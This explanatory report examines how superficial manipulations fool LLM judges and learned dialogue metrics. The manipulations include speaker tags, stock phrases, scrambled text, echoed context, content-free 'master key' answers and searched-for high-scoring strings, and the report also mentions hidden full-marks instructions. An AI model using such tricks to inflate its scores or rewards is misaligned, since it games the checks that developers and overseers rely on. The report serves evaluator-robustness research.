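# How superficial changes to a reply shift the scores of LLM judges and learned dialogue metrics

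## How automatic evaluators score a reply

An automatic evaluator is a program that takes a conversation or question and a reply to it, and returns a score for the reply. Developers of chatbots and other language systems use automatic evaluators to compare versions of a system, pick the best of several candidate replies, and supply the reward signal in training. The alternative is to pay people to score the replies. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, consider human evaluation more accurate but slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, since the same annotator may score differently depending on mood.

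The two main kinds of evaluator today are learned metrics and LLM judges. A learned metric is a model trained to output a quality score. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM), the type of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, prompted or fine-tuned to score, compare or accept replies. Researchers have found that scores from some evaluators of both kinds hold steady or even rise when a reply gains a label such as "teacher:", repeats the conversation, becomes ungrammatical, or is replaced by a stock phrase that ignores the question. Each evaluator's inputs and scoring method help explain why.

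### Why word overlap fails for conversation

The first automatic scores for dialogue came from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, counts how many short word sequences in a system's output also occur in a human-written reference, and lowers the score when the output is too short. This works tolerably well for translation because a sentence has fairly few good translations.

A conversational turn has no such small set of acceptable replies. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy et al., 2017) gives an example in which one speaker asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. The reference reply is "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" "Nah, let's do something active" is also a good reply, but it shares no words with the reference and gets a very low score. BLEU also ignores the conversation. If the previous turn had been a question about good recent movies,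 the same answer would have been irrelevant, but its overlap with the reference would not have changed.

Lowe and colleagues compared human ratings of 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations with scores from the two-word version of BLEU and found a rank correlation of 0.039, where 1 would mean identical ordering and 0 no relation. Overlap scores are also easy to game. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) strung together the ten most common tokens in a dialogue dataset (a full stop, a comma and eight words like "the" and "of") and used that string as every reply. It scored 25.6 on F-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference, 3.6 points higher than a neural network trained to hold the conversations.

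Collecting several references per conversation helps somewhat, but nobody can write down every acceptable reply, so researchers began training models to score replies.

### Four learned metrics

ADEM, which Lowe and colleagues built in 2017, was an early attempt. It takes the conversation, the system's reply and a reference reply, and predicts the score from 1 to 5 that a person would give. A recurrent neural network, which processes text word by word, first turns each of the inputs into a list of numbers, a vector. Write c for the conversation, r for the reference and r̂ for the system's reply. The score is then

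score = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

The first term is high when the reply's vector fits the conversation's, and the second is high when it fits the reference's. Training adjusts the matrices M and N to bring the output close to the human ratings, and the constants α and β start the predictions in the range from 1 to 5. On replies held back from training, ADEM reached a rank correlation of 0.428 with human scores, against 0.051 for BLEU. Human raters tended to favour short replies, so Lowe and colleagues rebalanced the training examples to keep ADEM from scoring by length. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that the metric could still score a reply wrongly when its words were put in reverse order.

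ADEM still uses a reference reply. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (Zhao, Lala and Kawahara, 2020) retrained it on everyday English conversations and tested it on 90 replies, 13 of which were the original human ones. When those 13 were removed, the correlation of ADEM's reference term with human ratings fell from 0.32 to 0.21. ADEM's scores also varied much less than human scores, with a standard deviation of 0.30 compared with 1.40. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a reference mostly helps a metric recognise the reference itself, and helps much less in separating good replies from bad ones among the rest.

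As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues proposed dropping the reference. A reference-free evaluator computes its score from the conversation and the reply alone. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 metrics, about half of them reference-free. Before this approach became popular, Lowe and colleagues had pointed out that checking a reply against a known good one is much easier than working out its quality from the conversation. A reference-free metric needs another signal to stand in for quality, and each of the following three uses a different one.

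USR, the metric in Mehri and Eskenazi's paper, is trained on ordinary human conversations without quality ratings. It takes the conversation, the reply and, where there is one, a fact that the reply should use. Three models built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, score different qualities. The first estimates fluency from how predictable each word of the reply is, given the words around it. The second was trained to retrieve the right reply for a conversation, and its output is used to measure relevance. The third was trained to match replies with facts, and it estimates whether the reply uses the fact. USR reports these scores separately, as submetrics, and combines them into an overall score with weights that the user can change.

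DialogRPT uses popularity. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, assembled 133 million pairs of replies from the discussion site Reddit. For the popularity models, each pair answers the same comment and was posted within the same hour, because early replies attract more attention whatever their quality. The model learns to give the higher score to the reply that drew more feedback. DialogRPT consists of five such models, all based on GPT-2, and each returns a number between 0 and 1. Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT*, the software's project page, lists what they predict:

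- updown: how likely the reply is to get the most upvotes;
- depth: how likely it is to start the longest follow-up thread;
- width: how likely it is to get the most direct replies;
- human-vs-random: how relevant it is to the conversation;
- human-vs-machine: how likely it is that a person wrote it.

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, give the composite formula from the original implementation:

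score = (updown + 0.48 × depth − 0.5 × width) × 0.5 × (human-vs-random + human-vs-machine)

The weights in the first bracket come from an experiment in which people chose the reply they would rather send or receive. Width has a negative weight, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a preference for replies that do not address too broad an audience. In their example, the reply "Me too!" to the comment "I love NLP!" (natural language processing) scores 0.171 for updown, 0.043 for depth and 0.033 for width, so the bracket comes to about 0.18. A reply that offers a free textbook scores 0.612, 0.409 and 0.319, which gives about 0.65.

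No part of this formula checks whether the reply answers the question. The closest component is the human-vs-random model, which learned relevance by distinguishing real replies from human replies picked at random. In a test on pairs of one human and one machine-generated reply, a model with only this training ranked the human reply higher 41.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. It scored anything on topic as relevant, so the composite also needs the human-vs-machine model.

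UniEval turns scoring into a set of yes/no questions. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, write one question for each quality; for the coherence of a summary it is "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The question goes into the model along with the text, and the score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two permitted answers:

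score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If UniEval's model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The same model can score many qualities because only the question changes. UniEval is built on T5, an older text-to-text model, and is small by current standards, with about 800 million parameters. Its dialogue version was trained on synthetic examples based on Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations in which people discuss given facts. For conversations without such facts, Vasselli and colleagues computed an overall score by weighting content and relevance at 0.4 each and grammar at 0.2.

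### Three forms of LLM judge

A general language model can score a reply without being trained as a metric. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM judge as a function that takes the texts to evaluate and a context containing the instructions, the criteria and perhaps a few worked examples. The output can be a score, a preference or a label, depending on the instructions.

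In the first form, the judge grades one reply on a scale, usually from 1 to 5. Vasselli and colleagues' prompt is typical. It defines content quality, grammaticality and relevance, and describes what a 1, a 3 and a 5 mean for each. It also includes instructions to give an overall score, which should not be an average. The conversation follows, with a speaker's name before every turn, and then the candidate reply. The prompt ends with an instruction to output only scores. Vasselli and colleagues then averaged the overall score with the submetrics because that average matched human ratings best.

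In pairwise evaluation, the judge receives two replies to the same conversation and picks the better one, so it does not have to interpret a rating scale. However, the order of the replies can influence its choice, a problem known as position bias.

The yes/no form is for questions that have a definite answer. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and outputs whether the candidate is correct. Like BLEU, this form uses a reference, but a language model can match meaning as well as words, so it can accept "twelve" where the reference has "12". Developers use this form in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system produces answers and receives a reward for each accepted one. A mistaken "yes" then rewards the system for a wrong answer.

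### Direct and weighted scores

When an LLM judge grades a reply on a scale, there are two ways to read its score. The direct score is the number the judge writes. The weighted score is the average of all the scores the judge could have written, each weighted by its probability. These probabilities exist because a language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one.

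Suppose a judge gives the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The weighted score is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2. The direct score is 4 if the judge writes the most likely number. If the probabilities of 3 and 5 are swapped for a second reply, its weighted score is 3.8, but its direct score is still 4. The two replies tie under direct scoring, while the first ranks higher under weighted scoring. Such ties are common with direct scores, and they matter a good deal when testing whether an evaluator ranks a damaged reply below the original. Weighted scoring requires access to the model's token probabilities.

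### Validation against human ratings

Researchers usually validate an evaluator by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same replies, using a correlation coefficient to measure how well the two agree. For pairwise and yes/no judges, the simplest equivalent is the share of cases in which the judge and the human make the same choice.

For scores on a scale, Vasselli and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which compares orderings. Take every possible pair of replies and check whether the evaluator and the human ratings put the two in the same order. Tau is the number of pairs on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the number of all pairs. Four replies make six pairs; if evaluator and humans agree on five of them and disagree on one, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Identical orderings give 1, opposite orderings −1, and unrelated ones a value around 0.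 (Common versions of the formula add a correction for ties.)

On 100 everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, with nine rated replies to each, DialogRPT's composite had a tau of 0.016 with overall human ratings, so its ordering was close to random. UniEval's tau was 0.349. GPT-4o (May 2024 version) reached 0.562 with direct scores and 0.526 with weighted ones. If there were no ties, 0.562 would mean that GPT-4o ordered about 78 of every 100 pairs of replies the same way as the human ratings. UniEval did better on Topical-Chat, the source of its training examples, with a tau of 0.487, although Vasselli and colleagues had made sure that none of the test items were in its training data.

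People do not agree perfectly with each other either, and this puts the figures in proportion. When Mehri and Eskenazi had dialogue researchers rate replies from Topical-Chat for overall quality, the average rank correlation between two annotators was 0.72. USR's correlation with the human ratings on that dataset was 0.42 for single replies. It was a perfect 1.0 for whole systems, where each system counts once with its average score, but there were only a handful of systems to put in order. (These are Spearman correlations, which also compare rankings but run on a different scale from tau.)

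All of these figures describe genuine replies by people or dialogue systems. Vasselli and colleagues found that evaluators with similar correlations can react quite differently when someone tampers with a reply.

### What counts as a superficial manipulation

A superficial manipulation is a simple change that alters a reply or replaces it with another text, without adding quality or requiring knowledge of the evaluator's internals. Examples include Mehri and Eskenazi's string of ten common tokens and the reversed word order that caused errors in ADEM's scores. Vasselli and colleagues sort their manipulations into speaker tags, static responses, ungrammatical responses and repetitions of the context. For each kind, they measure the attack success rate, which is how often it succeeds against the human-written reply. Anyone could write these texts in a few seconds, and a dialogue system could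 produce most of them by accident.

An instruction hidden in a reply, such as a line telling the judge to award full marks, differs from a superficial change because it is meant to replace the judge's task. Text optimised against a particular model is also different. In one attack that Al Masoud and colleagues describe, a search program tried phrases on a small open model until it found strings of as few as four words that raised scores. These strings also raised scores from larger judges.

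## How the tests are built and scored

In January 2025, Vasselli and colleagues presented a benchmark that extends Vasselli and Watanabe's March 2024 test from *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*. In both, the experimenters take a conversation with a human reply, alter or replace that reply according to a fixed rule, have the evaluator score both versions, and count how often the manipulated version scores at least as high as the original.

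### Twenty manipulated replies

The 2025 benchmark uses 160 conversations, 100 from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat. The Topical-Chat conversations are based on given facts, which researchers call grounded dialogue. The manipulation test needs only the human reply to each conversation, which acts as the reference. The DailyDialog texts were in lower case, with spaces between words and punctuation, so Vasselli and Watanabe restored normal capitals and spacing before scoring.

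For each conversation, fixed rules then produce up to 20 manipulated replies:

- three speaker tags, which put a label such as "teacher:", "agent:" or "user:" in front of the human reply;
- seven static responses, which replace the reply with a stock phrase such as "I don't know", whatever the conversation is about;
- seven ungrammatical responses, which damage the human reply by deleting its punctuation, deleting very common words such as "the", keeping only nouns and verbs, keeping only nouns, jumbling the words, reversing them, or repeating some of them at random;
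- three context repetitions, which copy the previous turn, put the previous turn in front of the human reply, or (in grounded dialogue only) reuse the given fact.

Each evaluator therefore faces 19 comparisons for every DailyDialog conversation and 20 for every Topical-Chat conversation, 3,100 in all.

An invented exchange shows one manipulation from each category. A waiter asks, "Would you like something to drink?" and the human reply is "Yes, a soda with ice, please." The manipulated replies could be:

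- speaker tag: "teacher: Yes, a soda with ice, please."
- static response: "I don't know."
- ungrammatical response, with the words reversed: "please ice with soda a Yes"
- context repetition: "Would you like something to drink?"

The waiter could work out which drink to bring from the tagged reply, and probably from the reversed one, but not from the other two. The benchmark still counts all four the same way, which affects how far results can be compared between categories.

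Rules make the test easy to build and repeat, since nobody has to write the bad replies or check them one by one. But the rules don't depend on the conversation. "I don't know" is a good answer to some questions, and "I'm sorry, can you repeat?", another of the stock phrases from 2024, would suit a conversation in a noisy restaurant. A few of the evaluator's apparent mistakes will therefore be defensible judgements.

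### Mean shifts, success rates and false positives

Earlier work relied heavily on average scores, which can hide changes in individual scores. Sai and colleagues used ADEM to score human replies from a set of Twitter conversations, altered the replies, and scored them again. The original replies averaged 2.75, and so did the versions with their words in reverse order. Reversing the words did change individual scores, but it raised them about as often as it lowered them, so the changes cancelled out in the average. The reversed version scored higher than the original in 48.66% of cases, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.52.

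A mean can also make a large effect look small. ADEM gave the stock phrase "fantastic! how are you?" an average of 3.18 on a five-point scale, only 0.43 more than the human replies. Because ADEM's scores vary so little, that difference was enough for the phrase to score higher than the human reply in 86.93% of conversations.

The attack success rate avoids both problems because it compares the two replies within each conversation. It also suits evaluators that have to pick the best of several candidate replies. However, it doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a stock phrase that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by two points. The rate also depends on how good the reference replies are, so a stock phrase wins more easily in a dataset where people tend to give dull answers.

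In the text of their 2025 paper, Vasselli and colleagues define success as the reference reply winning, but their results table reports the reverse, the share of cases in which the manipulated reply scores at least as high as the reference. The 2024 version uses the table's definition throughout, so a lower rate is better. The numbers also make sense only under that definition. DialogRPT has a rate of 0.99 for the "teacher:" tag in the 2024 test, which under the definition in the 2025 text would mean that it almost always resists a manipulation that in fact nearly always works on it.

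Yes/no judges need a different measure because they do not compare two replies. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports false positive rates for "master keys", content-free answers such as a colon or the word "Solution". None of these answers is correct, so every acceptance is an error, and ties cannot occur. A judge can get a perfect rate of 0 by rejecting everything, so the rate means little without a measure of how the judge handles genuine answers. The paper therefore also gives each judge's accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions.

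An average false positive rate over many empty answers can hide one that the judge usually accepts. In a hypothetical test of ten phrases, a judge accepts one phrase 80% of the time and never accepts the other nine. The average false positive rate is 8%, but a system that learns to produce the one phrase will be rewarded 80% of the time.

When a grader uses more than two labels, researchers also have to decide which ones count as acceptance. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, grade answers to school science questions with five labels, one of them "partially correct". They replaced students' answers with constant strings and kept a control group of real answers. The model rejected over 90% of the constant strings, labelling them contradictory, irrelevant or outside the subject. Some of the rest were labelled partially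 correct, so the error rate depends on whether that label counts as acceptance.

### Ties

With direct scores, the attack success rate depends heavily on how the experimenters count ties. In an invented example, an LLM judge scores 100 tagged replies and their originals. The tagged reply wins 5 times, ties 22 times and loses 73 times. These results give an attack success rate of 0.05 if only wins count as successes, 0.16 if each tie counts as half a success, and 0.27 if ties count in full.

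Vasselli and Watanabe count ties in full, reasoning that an evaluator picking the best of several replies could choose the manipulated reply over a better one when the two tie. This cautious rule gives an upper limit on how often the manipulated reply would be chosen. If the system broke ties at random, it would choose that reply in only half of the tied cases, and the middle figure of 0.16 would be the better forecast. The 2025 paper reprints the GPT figures from 2024, so the cautious rule applies at least to those figures, and very probably to the rest of the benchmark.

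The rule affects some evaluators more than others. DialogRPT and UniEval return probabilities with many decimal places, so two different replies almost never get the same score. A GPT judge's score in the 2024 test is the average of four whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it can take only 17 values. Part of the gap between a GPT judge and UniEval can therefore come from the GPT judge's coarser scale.

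Switching from direct to weighted scores can therefore also lower a judge's success rate without making the judge more discerning. In the invented case, weighted scores would break most of the 22 ties. If half of them went each way, the rate would drop from 0.27 to 0.16.

Sai and colleagues count only outright wins, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the attack success rates. A low percentage is not necessarily a good result for ADEM, because the remaining cases include ties. When the researchers deleted names of people and places from the replies, the shortened version scored higher than the original in only 11.2% of cases, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. Many of the replies probably contained no names, so the deletion changed nothing and the scores tied.

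### One number for twenty manipulations

Vasselli and colleagues also summarise each evaluator's robustness on each dataset in a single figure. They average the success rates within each of the four categories, then average the four results. UniEval's figure on DailyDialog is 0.23.

The 2024 test lists a rate for each manipulation, which helps explain that figure. UniEval's average was 0.07 for speaker tags, 0.06 for stock phrases, 0.04 for ungrammatical replies and 0.76 for repeated context. The mean of these four is again 0.23. However, only two of the 20 manipulations repeated the context, while eight were stock phrases, so each repetition had four times the weight of each stock phrase. When all 20 count equally, UniEval's average falls to 0.12.

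The choice of average can change which evaluator looks better. The table gives both averages for the four evaluators in the 2024 test, calculated from the rates that Vasselli and Watanabe list. The GPT models are the November 2023 versions.

| Evaluator | Average of the 4 categories | Average of the 20 manipulations |
|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| UniEval | 0.23 | 0.12 |
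| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

GPT-4 is clearly more robust than UniEval on the average across categories, but the two are level on the plain average across single manipulations. There is some reason to prefer the category average, because the number of stock phrases on the list is arbitrary and adding ten more would shift the plain average. But the number of categories is arbitrary too. For a developer whose chatbot often echoes the user, both averages are misleading, and the relevant figure is the rate for repeated context.

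### Sampling error

With 100 DailyDialog conversations, each one accounts for 0.01 of a success rate, so the difference between 0.01 and 0.03 is two conversations. A rate of 0.50 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10 on DailyDialog and about ±0.13 on the 60 Topical-Chat conversations.

A manipulation that never succeeds in a test may still work occasionally. Suppose it works in 5% of conversations. The chance that it fails in all 60 conversations of a test is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 0.046, so no successes in 60 is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. For 100 conversations the corresponding limit is about 3%. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. A developer who generates a million replies would want to know whether the true rate is 3% or 0.003%, and neither dataset is large enough to tell.

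Averaging over a category helps less than one might expect from the number of comparisons. Three tags on 100 conversations make 300 comparisons, but each of the 100 human replies is used three times. If a reply is so dull that one tag does not lower its score, the other two probably won't either.

These margins cover only the choice of conversations, and wording can matter more. In the 2024 test, GPT-4's success rate was 0.17 for "teacher:" but 0.67 for "agent:", a difference far too large to be due to chance. Results from three tags are therefore a poor basis for predicting the result for a fourth.

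Many LLM judges can give the same text different scores on different runs, so a test that scores each reply only once mixes this randomness with the effect of the manipulation. To separate the two, the experimenter has to score some unchanged replies several times.

### Which way the score should move

The benchmark counts ties as successes, which assumes that every manipulated reply deserves a lower score than the original. This is hard to dispute for jumbled words but much less obvious for some other changes. Sai and colleagues had crowd workers rate 150 altered replies of several kinds on a scale from 1 to 5. Each original reply had averaged at least 4. Replies without punctuation averaged 4.83, so people hardly minded the change, while replies cut down to nouns, pronouns and verbs averaged only 2.78. Vasselli and Watanabe suggest that the GPT models may treat speaker tags as a change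 of speaker.

A test can set one of three expectations for the score, and failures are counted differently for each. When the score must fall, as with jumbled words, wins and ties for the manipulated reply both count as failures, so the invented counts of 5 wins, 22 ties and 73 losses give a failure rate of 0.27. When the score must not rise, as with missing punctuation, only the 5 wins count as failures, and the rate is 0.05. When the score must stay the same, as with an extra blank line, wins and losses both count as failures, and the rate is 0.78.

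An evaluator that ignored speaker tags would give the tagged reply and the original the same score every time. Because the benchmark counts ties as successful attacks, this evaluator's attack success rate would be 1.00, the worst possible, although many developers would consider its behaviour correct. For tags and punctuation, a high rate is therefore much more worrying when it comes mostly from wins than when it comes mostly from ties, but the published rates do not separate the two.

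A newer tool builds some of these expectations into its tests. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe an open-source library that generates tests for LLM judges. The team works at RAND, an American research organisation, which released the software in February 2026, and the paper followed in March. The library has two main groups of tests:

- Discriminative tests change the meaning, so the score should change too. A language model rewrites the reply so that it contradicts the original or breaks the grading rules, but keeps the topic and structure. A judge that approved the original should now reject the reply.
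- Consistency tests keep the meaning, so the score should stay where it was. RAND's *Reliability Tests*, the guide to the individual tests, lists extra blank lines, extra spaces within sentences, indented lines, paraphrases, and longer and shorter versions with the same content.

Another test submits the same text several times to measure the judge's randomness. The library has no tests with speaker tags, stock phrases or repeated context, so it complements the dialogue benchmark but cannot replace it.

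The two projects also produce their test items differently. A fixed rule can reverse a sentence but cannot write a fluent contradiction of it. Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the altered replies and Gemini 3 Pro check them, and human reviewers could then accept, edit or reject the results. The reviewers found nothing to correct in replies of ordinary length. When the task was to insert a violation into a record of an AI agent at work, they had to edit 14 of 16 records, mainly because the safety training of the model that wrote the changes interfered.

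Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick (all three 2025) as judges. They measured the share of items on which a judge's score matched a target label. The table shows this share in per cent, averaged over the four judges, for three collections: HarmBench (harmful content), FORTRESS (misuse and public safety) and PERSUADE (school essays). The judges mostly gave yes/no answers on HarmBench and FORTRESS, and grades from 1 to 6 on PERSUADE.

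| What the judge received | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text, repeated | 68.2 | 83.3 | 37.5 |
| Extra blank lines | 61.7 | 72.5 | 35.0 |
| Extra spaces | 55.0 | 82.5 | 52.5 |
| Indented lines | 50.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| Paraphrase | 71.7 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Longer version | 76.7 | 65.0 | 42.5 |
| Contradicted original | 63.3 | 50.0 | not tested |

The results for repeated text cast doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in formatting disturb judges more than changes in wording, at least for the PERSUADE essays. When those essays were repeated unchanged, the judges matched the target in only 37.5% of cases, less often than for essays with extra spaces, indented lines or new wording. The low figures for formatting there probably reflect the general difficulty of hitting an exact grade out of six. HarmBench fits the conclusion better, since agreement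 is lower after all three formatting changes than for either the repeated text or the paraphrase. FORTRESS shows the opposite, with higher agreement after every formatting change than after the paraphrase.

Each test also has only around ten items, because every alteration costs money and takes time to review. If a judge matches the target on five items out of ten, its true match rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Dev and colleagues call the results preliminary. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness Overview* lists confidence intervals among the library's standard outputs, and checking them before comparing percentages would help anyone who runs the library on their own judge.

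Another problem with consistency tests is that the alteration may change the meaning. Deng and colleagues added typing errors, scanning errors, synonyms and other changes to students' science answers, and found that synonyms lowered the grading model's accuracy the most. They examined two of the answers counted as wrongly marked down and found that a substituted word could change the meaning or break the grammar. In such a case the lower grade may well be right, and the fault lies with the program that picked the synonym. Paraphrases, which they also tested, did not lower the model's accuracy.

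### Fixed lists and automatic search

All these tests start from manipulations that somebody thought of in advance. A program can instead search for replies that score well. Sai and colleagues tried both methods on ADEM, so the two can be compared directly.

The search used 470,000 replies collected from customer-service conversations on Twitter. The simplest method was to score every reply for a given conversation and keep the highest-scoring one. A faster method used ADEM's internals to work backwards from a score between 4.6 and 4.9 to a reply vector that would produce it. It then retrieved 400 real replies with similar vectors and kept the one that scored highest.

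The full search found replies with an average score of 3.93, and the faster search reached 3.62. The original human replies averaged 2.75, and the best stock phrase on the fixed list averaged 3.18. The replies the search found were mostly irrelevant. In a sample of 250, human raters gave the top-scoring replies an average of 1.9 out of 5. For example, one high-scoring reply to a conversation about getting over a cold offered an autographed item and a link.

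A fixed list can therefore seriously underestimate how high a bad reply can score. If an evaluator passes, the result applies only to the listed manipulations and perhaps to similar ones. Search is a stricter test, and programs can also compose new replies from scratch, as Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) did with reinforcement learning in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*.

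Fixed lists still have some advantages over a search. Every evaluator faces the same 20 manipulations, so the results are comparable, whereas a search may find different replies for each evaluator. A fixed manipulation also makes a score easier to explain. If reversing the words barely changes a score, the evaluator is evidently making little use of word order, but a high score for an irrelevant tweet could have many explanations. A list is also very easy to run on a new model, though there appear to be no published results for the 20 manipulations on any judge released in 2026.

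## Speaker tags and other labels placed before a reply

Placing a speaker tag such as "teacher:" before a reply can change its score considerably without adding anything to its content. One team showed this in a 2023 competition by submitting the same replies twice, once with a tag and once without.

### The "teacher:" tag in the BEA 2023 competition

Tack, Kochmar and colleagues (2023) ran a competition for a workshop on language technology in education, which they describe in *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses*. Each system received 273 excerpts from online chats between an English teacher and a student, and had to write the teacher's next turn for each one. In one excerpt, the student has just completed the phrase "plug it in", and the real teacher then asks what to do when the battery is full.

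Two automatic metrics scored the replies. BERTScore compares the words of a reply with those of the real teacher's reply, using vectors from a language model so that words with similar meanings count as similar. DialogRPT, the metric trained on Reddit feedback, uses only the conversation and the reply. The leaderboard ordered systems by the mean of their ranks on BERTScore's F1 and DialogRPT's composite score. Human raters evaluated only the top three entries.

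The team with the duplicate replies came from Cornell University. Hicke, Masand and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses*, explain that they told GPT-4 (March 2023 version) to act as a patient, helpful and kind teacher, and showed it the five most similar conversations from the dataset. Their paper does not mention the tag, but Tack and colleagues list the scores of both versions:

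| DialogRPT score | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with "teacher:" | Real teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| updown (upvotes) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| human-vs-random (relevance) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| human-vs-machine | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| composite | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The tag raised the composite by 0.11. Six of the ten entries had composites between 0.34 and 0.37, so adding one word changed the score more than switching between any of those six systems would. BERTScore hardly changed, with an F1 of 0.70 for both versions.

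On DialogRPT's composite, the GPT-4 replies went from sixth place to first. Their mean rank over both metrics improved from 6.0 to 3.0, which moved them from sixth to third on the leaderboard. Vasselli and Watanabe mention a five-place jump on the leaderboard, but that figure fits only the DialogRPT ranking. Third place was enough to reach the human evaluation. Without the tagged entry, another team's GPT-3.5 system would have been evaluated instead.

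The human raters, who worked in education, ranked the tagged GPT-4 replies below the other two finalists but above the real teachers' replies. So the tag did not get bad replies into the final. Tack and colleagues do not say whether the raters saw the tag. If they did, it may have influenced them too, because one of the three questions they answered was which reply a teacher was more likely to have said.

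The tag raised the composite through its popularity term, which is multiplied by the average of the relevance and human-vs-machine scores. That average fell from 0.955 to 0.92 with the tag, or by about 4%. Dividing each composite by its average gives a popularity term of roughly 0.38 without the tag and 0.51 with it, a rise of about 35%. These popularity figures are estimates, because they are calculated from averages over all 273 replies. DialogRPT's relevance model gave the tagged replies lower scores, but it had far too little influence on the composite to offset the gain in popularity.

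It is less clear why the tag would make a reply look popular. Reddit users may often write jokes as short scripts, with a name before each line, and these jokes may attract upvotes. A model trained on such comments could learn to associate the format with popularity. Counting tagged comments in the training data would be a simple way to check.

### Results for learned metrics and LLM judges

Vasselli, who had led the paper on the competition's winning system, went on to test speaker tags more systematically. The next table gives the attack success rates of three tags on the 100 DailyDialog conversations, counting ties as successes. The GPT judges used direct scores. The first four rows come from Vasselli and Watanabe's 2024 test, and the last two from Vasselli and colleagues' larger 2025 benchmark.

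| Evaluator | "teacher:" | "agent:" | "user:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| UniEval | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

DialogRPT, whose scores almost never tie, scored the tagged reply higher in nearly every conversation, whichever tag it had. The competition result therefore also holds for human replies and for everyday conversations unrelated to teaching. UniEval, by contrast, scored the tagged reply lower in more than 90% of conversations.

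Newer GPT judges were not always more robust. All three tags succeeded more often against the January 2024 version of GPT-4 than against the November version. For "user:" the difference was 19 conversations out of 100, which is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o was much more robust than both, although "agent:" and "user:" still succeeded in about four conversations out of ten.

All these rates come from everyday small talk. The tags succeeded much less often on Topical-Chat, so a rate from one dataset doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

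Vasselli and colleagues also looked at the submetrics. Adding a tag hardly lowered the score for naturalness, where one would most expect a drop, since nobody starts a spoken sentence with "agent:". Some judges gave a higher score for content when the tag was present, which is hard to defend because the tag gives the other speaker no information.

### Possible explanations

Vasselli and Watanabe's idea that the GPT judges interpret a tag as a change of speaker fits some details of their prompt. The prompt describes a conversation between two individuals, and its definition of relevance includes "Pay close attention to the speaker." "User" and "agent" are common names for the two sides of a customer-service chat, so a judge might accept either as normal in a transcript. A teacher would be out of place in most everyday conversations, and "teacher:" had the lowest success rate with all four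 GPT judges.

However, a change of speaker should often lower the score. In the earlier restaurant example, if the judge took "agent:" to mean the waiter, the reply would read as the waiter ordering the soda, and its relevance score should drop. A better test of this explanation would score each reply three times, with the name of the right speaker, the other speaker, or somebody new in front of it. If the judge takes the tag to identify the speaker, only the right name should leave the score unchanged.

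Ties on a coarse scale probably account for many of the successes, but they cannot explain the differences between the three tags, because the replies and the scale are the same for each. The word in the tag must therefore affect the judge's score. GPT-4o marked the reply down in 99 of 100 conversations when the tag was "teacher:", so its scale is fine enough to register a tag, but it did so in only 58 when the tag was "agent:".

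The layout of the prompt could also affect the scores, since it shows a speaker's name before every turn of the conversation. If the program also prints a name before the candidate reply, the tagged version has two labels in a row, which looks like a mistake. If it does not, the tagged version matches the other turns, and the untagged original is the only turn without a label. A developer can check which case applies by printing the full text the judge receives, and can then repeat the test with the names removed. Chat models also use special role tokens to separate the speakers, and text that imitates these tokens could cause a judge to misidentify where a reply begins and ends.

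DialogRPT has no prompt, so prompt layout cannot explain its scores. Tags quite possibly affect learned metrics and LLM judges for unrelated reasons.

### Whether an unchanged score is an error

The right score for a tagged reply depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Chat logs often include the speakers' names, and deducting points for the names would only add noise when a developer compares replies in those logs.

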